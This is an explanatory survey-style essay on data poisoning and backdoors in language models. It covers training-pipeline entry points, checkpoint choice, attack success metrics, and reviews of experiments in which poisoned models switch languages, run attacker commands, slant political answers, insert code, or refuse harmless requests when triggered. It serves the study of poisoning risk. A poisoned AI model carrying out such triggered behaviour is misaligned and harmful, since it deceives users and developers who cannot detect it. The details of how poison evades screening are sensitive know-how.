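# Where Poisoned Training Enters a Language Model Experiment: Starting Checkpoint and Pipeline Position

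## How a chat model is trained and where poisoned data can enter

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data rather than through changes to the finished model. The attacker places examples in a dataset that a developer will later train on, and the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants from them. With language models, the usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen phrase appears in the input.

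Chat models go through several training stages that use different data from different suppliers, so poisoning one can mean planting a web page or corrupting a batch of human ratings. Researchers who want to measure the danger must first choose a starting checkpoint, the saved model weights from which the poisoned training begins, and a pipeline position, the training stage at which the poison goes in. Both choices affect the measured success rate of the attack, so two papers that each report a 90% success rate may have measured rather different attacks.

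### One pipeline from start to finish

When developers release only a model's final weights, outsiders have to guess what data it was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI instead publishes nearly everything about how its models are trained. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the institute's family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage.

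In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across 5.9 trillion tokens of text. About 76% of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so in effect anyone who puts up a web page can supply training data. Another 14% comes from academic PDFs and 7% from GitHub code. The developers start with 252.6 billion crawled documents and keep 9.7 billion after applying quality rules and removing duplicates. But the rules target spam, repetition and text in other languages, so a fluent planted page can pass them.

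Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, and one that teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no dedicated training to follow instructions or refuse requests. This description does not quite fit OLMo 3, because its developers deliberately included some instruction examples in the 100 billion tokens. Training to this point took about 47 of the 56 days they spent on the original 32B Think model, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. They put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million. Cost is a large part of why poisoning researchers tend to download a checkpoint that someone else has trained.

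The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. OLMo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. SFT for the Instruct version uses about 2.15 million prompts, many from public collections such as WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. Other language models wrote most of the answers. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, supplied much of the Think data, and for Instruct the developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. According to Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3*, both versions learn from the outputs of a range of leading open and closed models.

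When a developer regenerates the answers in a public dataset, any bad answers an attacker added are lost, but any odd phrases the attacker planted in the prompts remain. SFT also does not always start from a base model. The Instruct version's SFT starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, because this raised its average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a trial.

The third stage trains on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled. OLMo 3 Instruct uses about 260,000 prompts here and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate scoring model. For many pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) writes the preferred response and a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) writes the rejected one. The developers assume the large model's response is better, so nobody judges these pairs. For other pairs, a GPT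 model ranks the responses. This pipeline therefore has no human annotators who could corrupt the labels. Plenty of research still relies on human comparisons, and the best-known public set is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The program compares maths answers with a reference solution, runs code against test cases, and uses small functions to check whether a response obeyed constraints in the prompt. Open-ended chat has no right answer, so a judge model, Qwen3 32B, grades it between 0 and 1. To poison this stage, an attacker would have to corrupt the reference answers, the tests or the judge.

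Safety training is mixed into other training stages. Three public safety datasets supply about 5% of the Instruct SFT prompts and 10% of its preference prompts, while the list of reinforcement learning data has no safety category. The 7B Instruct model scores 89.5 on the developers' safety evaluation after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end, so the later stages did not improve its score overall. The 32B Think model scores 64.8 after SFT and 83.6 after a much longer run of reinforcement learning. The stage at which a model learns to refuse can therefore differ between models and needs to be checked for each one.

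Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages are. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, argue that instruction and preference data often come from third parties whose integrity the developer cannot always verify. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is privately curated and usually safe, and regard the open web as the weak point. OLMo 3 is closer to the first description because it uses public prompt collections and borrowed answers. But it is an open research project, and a commercial laboratory may well have tighter control over the data it buys.

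### What each objective pushes the model to do

Four formulas cover most of the training in poisoning experiments, and Sanderson and colleagues set them out in a common notation. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

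This trains the model to make every response in the dataset more probable, and it treats poisoned and honest responses the same way. The starting checkpoint supplies only the initial weights and does not appear in the formula.

A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to score responses. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $r$ for the score and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, its loss is

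$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The loss pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an attacker who can swap the labels reverses what the model learns from that pair without writing any text.

PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the chat model to earn a high score from that reward model. It maximises

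$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that PPO started from. The KL term measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The objective therefore favors responses that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

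DPO skips the reward model and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, both relative to the starting model. At the first step, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair, whatever the starting checkpoint.

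So PPO and DPO both contain the starting checkpoint as a term. A standard result shows how much that can matter. The policy that maximises the PPO objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and DPO's loss comes from rearranging the same expression. Suppose a poisoned reward model scores a harmful answer one point above a refusal, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum the odds of the harmful answer go up by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A starting model that gave the harmful answer at odds of 1 to 100 ends at 220 to 1 in favour. One that gave it at odds of 1 to a million ends at about 1 to 45 against. The poison and the settings are identical, and the first model fails almost every time while the second mostly refuses. (The numbers are invented, and real runs stop short of the optimum. They also learn only from responses the model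 happens to produce, which would probably widen the gap.)

If an earlier stage was poisoned, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already contains the backdoor, and the penalty discourages the model from losing it. Experiments differ, though, on how much of a backdoor remains after clean training.

OLMo 3 is an exception. Ettinger and colleagues drop the KL term from their reinforcement learning, a choice they describe as common practice, so the starting checkpoint no longer appears in the formula. The checkpoint still has some influence because it generates the first answers that are scored. For the 7B Think model, the developers also used it to filter the training data, sampling eight answers per prompt and removing any prompt it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

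### Triggers, backdoors and two success rates

In one harmless experiment from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a model switches from English to German after a particular phrase. Poisoning means putting examples that teach this switch into the training data. The phrase is the trigger, and the backdoor is the learned behaviour of producing German after the phrase and ordinary English otherwise.

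Sanderson and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as a probability over test prompts. If $T(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger added and $B$ is the set of responses the attacker wants, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_x\big[\pi(T(x)) \in B\big], \qquad \text{untriggered rate} = \Pr_x\big[\pi(x) \in B\big].$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 English prompts, and the model replies in German to 900 of them when the phrase is added and to 20 when it is not. The ASR is 90% and the untriggered rate is 2%, so the phrase causes most of the German replies. If the model had replied in German to 850 prompts without the phrase, the ASR would still be 90%, but the model would usually be answering in German whether or not the phrase was present.

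Language switching is also convenient because researchers can measure it at any stage, even partway through pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to measure because its effect shows only in a model that otherwise refuses, and a base model may comply with or without the trigger. A high ASR on such a model is little evidence of a backdoor without the untriggered rate for comparison.

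It also helps to run the triggered prompts through a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues ran both this test and the untriggered one for an attack that makes a software agent run an attacker's command. Their largest poisoned model produced the command on 92.7% of triggered prompts under the more effective of their two triggers. On prompts without a trigger, their poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. The unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger.

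That 92.7% should not be compared with an ASR from single attempts, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the command. They argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems fair. But a model that produced the command on just 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93% by this count.

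Poisoning rates can mislead in a similar way. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tune on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which teach refusal, and calculate the SFT poisoning rate as a share of the refusal examples. Their 2% rate is 90 examples, or 0.37% of the full dataset.

It also matters when an ASR was measured. An ASR measured right after the poisoned stage describes a model that, in production, might still go through months of further work. End-of-pipeline ASR is the rate measured after every later training stage has run.

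### Three setups

Most relevant experiments follow one of three designs. Whether a result carries over to a deployed model depends on how closely the experiment matches the situation in its row.

| Setup | Starting checkpoint | Poisoned data | Supposed attacker | Training that would follow in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tune | Base model | SFT prompts and responses | A contributor to a public instruction dataset, or a contractor who writes answers | Preference training, then usually more reinforcement learning |
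| Vendor preference data | Model that has finished SFT but not preference training | Preference pairs | An annotator or a data vendor | PPO against the corrupted reward model, if the developer uses one, then any later safety or reinforcement learning stages |
| Customer fine-tune | Aligned chat model, with its developer's instruction, preference and safety training complete | The customer's own training file | The customer, or whoever supplied the customer's data | Usually none |

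The first fine-tune and the customer fine-tune can use the same loss and even the same poisoned file, but they start from different models. The first starts from a base model, which has no trained refusals for the poison to overcome, though the developer still has most of the safety training to do afterward. The customer fine-tune starts from an aligned chat model that already has trained refusals, and the resulting model normally goes straight into use.

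Two experiments that both poison preference data can test quite different routes, a distinction the table does not show. DPO trains the chat model directly on the corrupted pairs. With PPO, the pairs must first corrupt the reward model, which must then reward the chat model for bad behaviour in its own sampled answers when the trigger is present.

Pretraining is a fourth point where poisoned data can enter. Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in OLMo 3's order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after every stage. Few experiments in the other three setups run the full pipeline, partly because it costs far more than starting from a downloaded checkpoint and stopping after one round of fine-tuning.

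## What an experiment must match to say something about a deployed model

In a developer's own pipeline, the stage at which poisoned data enters also determines which model is trained on it. Developers run SFT before preference training, so preference data is always used to train a model that has finished SFT. Researchers can choose the stage and the starting model separately. For example, they can download a finished chat model, fine-tune it on the kind of data a developer would give a base model, and do no further training.

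The starting checkpoint determines the model's existing knowledge and refusal behaviour. The pipeline position determines which training comes before and after the poison in the pipeline that the experiment represents. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, draws much the same distinction. It sorts attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, separately records whether the model was a base or an instruct model at that point, and calls the two "orthogonal dimensions". Its phases divide a single fine-tune, but the distinction also applies to a developer's whole pipeline.

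A paper can use both kinds of starting checkpoint. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned datasets that also raise a developer's benchmark scores, which gives the developer a reason to adopt them. They started from Instruct models (the usual label for a developer's aligned chat release) for a multiple-choice task and a sentiment task, and from pretrained models for a task about wrongly refusing harmless questions. The grid below shows their experiments alongside two others.

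| Starting checkpoint | Training ends with the poison | More training follows the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Wu and colleagues: poisoned SFT, wrongful-refusal task | Sanderson and colleagues: poisoned SFT, then DPO or PPO |
| Aligned chat model | Wu and colleagues: poisoned SFT, multiple-choice task | Li and colleagues: poisoned SFT, then 50 examples of refusals |

Li and colleagues ran one attack in all four cells, using base and Instruct versions of a Llama and a Qwen model, and the outcome varied between cells and between the two model families. So saying that a paper poisons SFT data doesn't fully describe the experiment. Wu and colleagues' headline ASR range of 82% to 100% covers 30 configurations, of which 20 began from an Instruct model and 10 from a pretrained one.

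### Four premises

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 90%, and a reader concludes that deployed chat models are at risk. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. An attacker could write to the data that the experiment poisoned.
2. The starting checkpoint resembles the model that would meet this data in production.
3. The researchers also ran the training that would come afterwards.
4. They compared the model's behaviour with and without the trigger.

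If no attacker could have planted the data, the 90% overstates the risk, even if it was measured correctly. The kind of access matters too. Li and colleagues separate attackers who can add training examples from those who can edit the model's weights, those who publish a poisoned add-on for others to download, and those who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service. An ASR obtained by editing weights tells us little about what a contractor who writes training answers could achieve. The evidence on contractors is itself thin. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that outsiders often supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of planting web pages.

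An attacker who can write to the training data also gains nothing if the poison disappears before training. Most experiments put the poisoned examples straight into the final training file. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a language model paraphrases the examples first, as developers often do to make more data. Rare-word triggers disappeared under all three paraphrasing models. Topic triggers survived in more than 99% of examples, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. An experiment that skips the paraphrasing would therefore greatly overstate the rare-word attack but hardly overstate the topic attack.

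An experiment can also give the attacker too little access. In a pipeline with PPO, Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's data had little effect, but poisoning both worked. If a real attacker could reach both datasets, testing either one alone underestimates the attack's effect.

A mismatched checkpoint can push the ASR in either direction. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, a start without trained refusals makes the ASR too high. But the model's knowledge matters too, and there the error can run the other way. Earlier researchers had found that poisoning one or two languages could spread a backdoor to more than ten others, with success rates generally above 90%, in BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tried a simplified version on three base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and got 0% in every one of 24 cross-language tests.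 Someone who had only ever used small models might have dismissed the attack. (The comparison isn't clean, though. The English backdoor reached only about 1% in English itself on the 3B Llama, so there was very little to transfer.)

The same survey has an example of the opposite error, where testing on an old checkpoint can make an attack look more effective than it is on newer models. BadEdit, an attack that edits the weights directly, had near-perfect success on GPT-2 according to the paper that introduced it, but reached at most 40% on the three newer base models.

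Leaving out the later training usually makes a refusal-breaking backdoor look too strong. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, SFT poisoning alone gave an attack success rate above 90%, and clean PPO afterwards brought it close to zero.

But Hu and colleagues saw the ASR of their software agents rise after clean SFT. It was low right after the poisoned pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Clean SFT taught it that format, and the backdoor appeared. Li and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone adjusts a model's weights before release so that a user's ordinary fine-tuning switches the backdoor on. The released model would pass a test that its fine-tuned version would fail. The attack's inventors showed this only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to large ones. Still, it shows that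 an ASR measured in the middle of a pipeline is not always an upper bound on the final model's ASR.

How much training follows the poisoning depends on who uses the model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker implants the backdoor before release. The experiment then fine-tunes the model as users might, first on clean examples of the poisoned task and later on programming and maths problems. This is a reasonable picture of what happens to an open-weight model, but not to a chat model that people only use through a website.

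An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that an ASR can mislead when it is reported without the untriggered rate. They trained models to operate a computer, using data in which half the examples were backdoored. Every model produced the malicious command on 100% of triggered prompts. On clean prompts, the 1B Llama base model produced it 5% of the time and the 3B Llama base model produced it 100% of the time. The two models have the same ASR, but only the smaller one has a backdoor. The larger one is arguably more dangerous to run, but its developer would notice the behavior early in testing.

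The scoring method can add to the problem. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues define ASR as one minus the refusal rate, and they detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". If a base model produces off-topic text without such a phrase, it counts as a successful attack. The model will usually do the same without the trigger, and the high untriggered ASR then reveals the error.

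Some papers use a different baseline. Wu and colleagues report

$$\Delta_{\text{ASR}} = \text{ASR}(\text{after fine-tuning}) - \text{ASR}(\text{before fine-tuning}),$$

with the trigger present both times. This removes any habit the starting model already had, but it misses a behaviour that fine-tuning has spread to every prompt. If a model goes from 1% to 95% on triggered prompts and also shows the behaviour on 95% of untriggered ones, $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is 94 points and the trigger's own effect is zero.

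When the trigger is a topic, removing it changes the whole prompt, so the comparison must use prompts about other topics. The wrongful-refusal task provides good evidence that the topic caused the poisoned Qwen model's refusals. The model refused 92% of harmless requests on the attacker's chosen topics, but it scored about 90% on the benchmark of harmless requests about other topics, where a higher score means fewer refusals. A model fine-tuned without the task-specific data scored 53% on that benchmark.

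### Experiments that are hard to place

A paper's description of an experiment doesn't always show which setup the experiment belongs to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* labels one part safety instruction fine-tuning, but the experiment starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had finished its developer's safety training. The researchers kept only harmful questions that this model already refused and used its refusals as the clean answers, so the clean safety examples can't have taught it much.

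Judged by its checkpoint and pipeline position, this experiment is a fairly realistic customer fine-tune. It does not match a developer's first round of safety training, because the starting checkpoint and the later stages differ. It is unclear whether the checkpoint mismatch raises or lowers the ASR overall. The model had already been trained to refuse, which would lower the ASR, but it could also already follow instructions, which might raise it.

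In a small preference experiment, Wu and colleagues applied DPO to public checkpoints that had already gone through SFT, because they lacked the computing budget to run SFT themselves. This still closely matches the vendor setup, since a vendor's preference data would also be used after SFT. The low success rates they found are therefore relevant to that setup, or at least to the version that uses DPO. However, a checkpoint whose name mentions SFT does not always show whether the uploader started from the base model or from the Instruct version, which would normally have had earlier preference and safety training.

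The label "base" is also becoming less reliable. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset made by rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines to help a user and explains why. A model pretrained on this data has seen many refusals before SFT starts. Its developer could still release it as a base model, but under the definition used here it is only partly one, like OLMo 3.

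*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares three base models on a test of harmful completions before any SFT. The ordinary one failed 9.9% of the time, and two whose pretraining included safety reflections failed 2.9% and 1.0% of the time. A poisoning experiment on the last of these would start from roughly a tenth of the ordinary model's failure rate, though both would be described as base models.

Ordinary base models, too, may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states the usual view that base models do not refuse harmful requests, and reports that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in their internal activations. It also finds that base models' activations already line up with that direction on harmful instructions, but mostly don't on harmless ones. Perhaps safety training connects refusals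 to this existing distinction. If so, two base models that both comply with every request could still differ in how quickly they learn to refuse, or to stop refusing. The sensible precaution is to test the checkpoint on harmful requests before poisoning it and to publish the result.

### Why researchers use convenient setups anyway

Few groups could satisfy all four premises. Li and colleagues ran their whole benchmark on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory in total, which they say is what most researchers have. Each configuration in the main experiments by Wu and colleagues took about two hours, which let them test 30 configurations. They ran each one only once, so they cannot say how much the results vary by chance.

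A realistic experiment requires even more training when the backdoor unlocks harmful answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* explains that every pretraining run would have had to finish, and then go through instruction and safety training, before anything could be measured, so it tested language switching instead.

The right checkpoint may also be unavailable, because commercial developers rarely publish intermediate ones. The open Pythia models do come with intermediate weights, code and optimizer states. The same team used them to resume pretraining at three points, about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through. With the learning rate held equal, four batches of poisoned data were enough for a high ASR at every point. Closed services don't allow this kind of experiment. The researchers could not explain why GPT-3.5-turbo needed more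 poisoned examples than Llama, because OpenAI had not published how its fine-tuning service trains models.

The Pythia comparison is also a good argument for isolating one stage, because it changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, which a full pipeline rarely permits. If a backdoor is missing after five stages, you can't tell from the end-of-pipeline ASR alone whether it never formed or a later stage removed it. But isolating a stage hides interactions between stages, such as the one in the two-dataset attack on PPO.

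Whether a convenient setup is good enough depends on the claim. One case is enough to show that something is possible, even with an unrealistic checkpoint, as long as the claim doesn't go beyond what the experiment tested. For example, the finding that a model learned a backdoor from 250 documents is a result about learning. The team that obtained it says it has not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, because it has not shown that a backdoor persists through realistic post-training.

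Comparisons often carry over to a deployed model as well, provided that whatever the experiment leaves out would affect both sides about equally. For example, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage both in models trained from scratch and in resumed Pythia runs, with different backdoors, which is some evidence that resuming from a checkpoint didn't create the result. Rankings of attacks are less reliable. In the Pythia experiments, three ways of mixing in the poison all reached an ASR of nearly 100%, so an experiment that ended there would have ranked them as equal. During clean training afterwards, their ASRs fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first was later the higher of the two.

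An experiment's explanation is most likely to apply to a deployed model when it depends only on properties the deployed model shares. For example, paraphrasing removes a meaningless trigger word because the word adds nothing to the meaning of the text, and this is true whichever checkpoint the developer trains next. An explanation that relies on the model not refusing requests applies only to models that don't refuse. The percentage an experiment reports is the hardest result to generalize, because it depends on all four premises at once and some of the errors raise it while others lower it.

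## Poisoning the first supervised fine-tuning of a base model

People outside the developer's team often supply the prompts and answers for SFT. An attacker could contribute to a public instruction dataset, write answers as a contractor, or run a language model whose outputs other developers train on.

### Who could supply the examples

Public datasets are the easiest of these for an attacker to reach. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace et al., 2023) notes that Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions, encouraged anyone to submit data, and that OpenAI trained on its users' prompts. FLAN-PaLM, an early instruction-tuned model, drew on more than a thousand open datasets. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav et al., 2023) describes another route, in which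 the attacker publishes a new dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it.

A contractor who writes demonstrations controls both the prompt and the answer. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that volunteers can join some crowd-sourced annotation projects anonymously. Paid contractors are presumably easier to trace.

The third attacker is a company whose model writes other people's training data. Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 instruction examples, consists of answers from a single OpenAI model. If the provider had quietly slanted that model's answers on one topic, every team that trained on Alpaca would have copied the slant. The experiments below come close to simulating this. In several of them, researchers gave a language model a hidden instruction and put its answers, but not the instruction, in the training data.

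In OLMo 3's pipeline, other models write most of the answers to public prompts, which protects it against some poisoned datasets but not others. AutoPoison, the attack in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, and Virtual Prompt Injection, the attack by Yan and colleagues, both pair ordinary prompts with slanted answers, so regenerating the answers removes the poison. But Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples with correct answers, which would still work if the developer regenerated the answers.

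At a large laboratory, a stranger can probably get prompts into the SFT data but would struggle to control the answers. Contractors and the providers of copied outputs are better placed, though this is partly guesswork because commercial laboratories publish so little about either. Yan and colleagues say that instruction data is not easy to access. A small team that trains a base model on a downloaded dataset has much less protection, because the attacker only needs the dataset to become popular.

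### What screening catches

Developers can also screen the data, which works best when the poison makes answers visibly worse. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score every example in a poisoned copy of Alpaca for accuracy, then removed the low-scoring examples, which made up more than four fifths of the dataset. Of the 520 poisoned examples, about 14 passed the filter when they were written to criticise Joe Biden, compared with about 106 when they were written to praise him. Training on the filtered data reduced the effect of the critical attack to roughly a clean model's level, but was less successful against the flattering one.

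AutoPoison reports a similar difference between two attacks. In one, the poisoned answers mention a fast-food brand, and in the other they refuse harmless requests. When GPT-4 rated the training examples out of 10, the clean ones averaged 8.07, the brand mentions 7.95 and the refusals 4.36. A quality filter would remove few of the brand mentions but probably many of the refusals, although scores for clean examples vary so much that AutoPoison considers even the refusals fairly well hidden.

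Wan and colleagues tried a filter based on the training loss, which is high when a model assigns the given answer a low probability. They trained briefly on the poisoned data, then removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which took out half the poison. After retraining, the ASR was 35.2%, down from 92.8%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3 points. The filter has to discard much more data if the loss is measured too early or too late. Removing half the poison meant discarding 22.4% of the data with a pretrained model that had not yet been fine-tuned, and 53.2% with a model trained for six epochs (passes through the data), because by then the model had learned the poisoned answers and their loss was no longer high.

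### The founding experiments

Four papers from 2023 showed that a small amount of poisoned instruction data can change a model's behaviour. Three started from pretrained models. The fourth, *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ran its main tests on FLAN-T5, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

| Experiment | Starting checkpoint | Poisoned examples | Target behaviour | Main result | Training afterwards |
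|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Pretrained T5, 770M to 11B parameters | 20 to 400, among about 5,000 | Classify negative texts as positive when they contain a chosen phrase | 92.8% with 100 wrongly labelled examples, 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled ones | None |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | OPT, 350M to 6.7B; Llama 7B; Llama 2 7B | 1% to 10% of 52,000 | Mention a brand, or refuse harmless requests, with no trigger | Brand mentions rose with the share of poison | None |
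| Yan and colleagues | Llama 7B, with some larger versions | 520 of 52,000 in the main tests | Give slanted answers on a topic, or insert a line into Python code | 44.5% negative answers about Biden; 39.6% of code answers altered | None |
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 80M to 11B; also Llama 2 and GPT-2 | As little as 1% of one task's dataset | Choose a particular label when a chosen instruction appears | 95.4% on average for the best attack | Some tests of further fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning from human feedback |

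The T5 experiment belongs in the base-model setup because the researchers did the instruction tuning themselves, with the poison mixed in. It is easy to misplace because the paper's title refers to instruction tuning and the finished models follow instructions. The researchers used ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting toxic comments and poisoned five of them. The backdoor also worked on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

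The same team also tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared, training on 756 tasks and testing on 119 others. The most effective poison cut scores on the held-out tasks by an average of 39.3 points. The poison was much weaker when it was concentrated in a few tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the phrase appeared. A contributor who can corrupt one narrow dataset can therefore do less damage to other tasks than the number of poisoned examples suggests.

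Xu and colleagues changed only the instructions, leaving the texts and labels alone. This worked much better than altering the texts, where the best method averaged 46%. Their strongest attack is hard to interpret because ChatGPT wrote the poisoned instructions to fit a set of flipped labels, so an unpoisoned model might sometimes give the attacker's label simply by following them. The main comparison gives the clean model's accuracy but not how often this happens. A more convincing version replaced the instruction with an irrelevant remark, which gives a clean model no reason to prefer any label, and still averaged 80.4%.

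FLAN-T5 was not a base model, but the researchers avoided instructions from its original training collection because they wanted it to learn the new ones from scratch. This makes the experiment closer to a first fine-tune than you would expect from its starting checkpoint, at least for the instructions tested.

Yan and colleagues studied a model closer to a chatbot. Their trigger is a topic, so the user does not have to type an unusual phrase. A Llama 7B trained on clean Alpaca data never answered negatively about Joe Biden, while the poisoned one did so 44.5% of the time. Answers on related topics hardly changed. The negative rate went from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. With only 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the dataset, the model still answered negatively about Biden 26% of the time.

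The poisoned model's 44.5% rate of negative answers is about the highest this test allows. Some of the test questions ask for a plain fact or a list of achievements, so a negative answer would be odd. Even the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers only 44% of the time when it was explicitly given the hidden instruction.

The same comparison casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. The attack produced 72% negative answers about OpenAI but only 32% about abortion, and the paper suggests that pretraining contains far more discussion of abortion, which makes the model's attitude harder to change. But the model that wrote the poison gave 76.5% and 34% negative answers on those two topics, so the poisoned model reached about 94% of that model's rate on both. The poisoned training answers about abortion were probably less negative to begin with.

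The code attack had a higher ceiling, since the OpenAI model inserted the line in 95.7% of its answers when told to, but the poisoned model did so in 39.6%. One of the paper's explanations for the gap is that the model was trained to write programs from a description but tested on completing unfinished ones.

None of these behaviours involves answering a harmful request, so the main results avoid the inflated jailbreak scores of models that never refused. A base model doesn't normally praise a particular brand or add a stray line to its code, so a clean fine-tuned model makes a fair comparison.

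### Does a larger model learn the poison more easily?

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models seemed more susceptible to poisoning. If this held generally, experiments on 7B models would understate the danger to the far larger models that companies deploy.

The evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed, even within single papers. In the sentiment attack on T5, the 3B model misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770M one. But in the attack on every task, the 11B model lost 25 points, compared with 36.9 for the 770M model. Larger OPT models mentioned the brand more often, but the middle-sized one was the fastest to learn to refuse. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama models with a method that updates only a small set of added weights, negative answers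 about Biden rose from 33% at 7B to 40.5% at 65B. When they updated all the weights, their code attack was weaker at 13B than at 7B.

Larger models may be better both at learning a consistent pattern and at ignoring examples that look like noise. The authors suggest that an inserted line of code may count as noise because it has nothing to do with the request. Whether or not this explanation is right, these results don't support a simple correction for model size.

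### The 2026 replication

Li and colleagues repeated AutoPoison and Virtual Prompt Injection on three newer base models (a 1B Llama, a 3B Llama and a 4B Qwen). They trained all the weights on Alpaca's 52,000 examples and, for these two attacks, tested the models without further training.

AutoPoison put the brand into 4% to 7.4% of answers with 10% of the data poisoned, while Virtual Prompt Injection scored between 64% and 72% with 1% poisoned. Li and colleagues conclude that tying a behaviour to a trigger is much more efficient than trying to spread it everywhere.

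A simpler explanation may be that the two attacks poisoned different shares of the relevant training examples. AutoPoison has no trigger, and 90% of its training examples showed the model answering similar questions without mentioning the brand. A model that imitated this data perfectly would mention the brand about 10% of the time, so 4% to 7.4% is not far from perfect imitation. In Virtual Prompt Injection, nearly every example on the chosen topic was poisoned, so perfect imitation would produce the behaviour almost every time, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

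AutoPoison also tested needless refusals, again poisoning 10% of the training data, and the models refused 24.4% to 27% of ordinary instructions. Imitation alone doesn't explain this result. A refusal may be easier to learn because it takes much the same form whatever the question. Clean versions of these small models might also have refused some of the 500 test instructions, but the reported results include no clean model for comparison.

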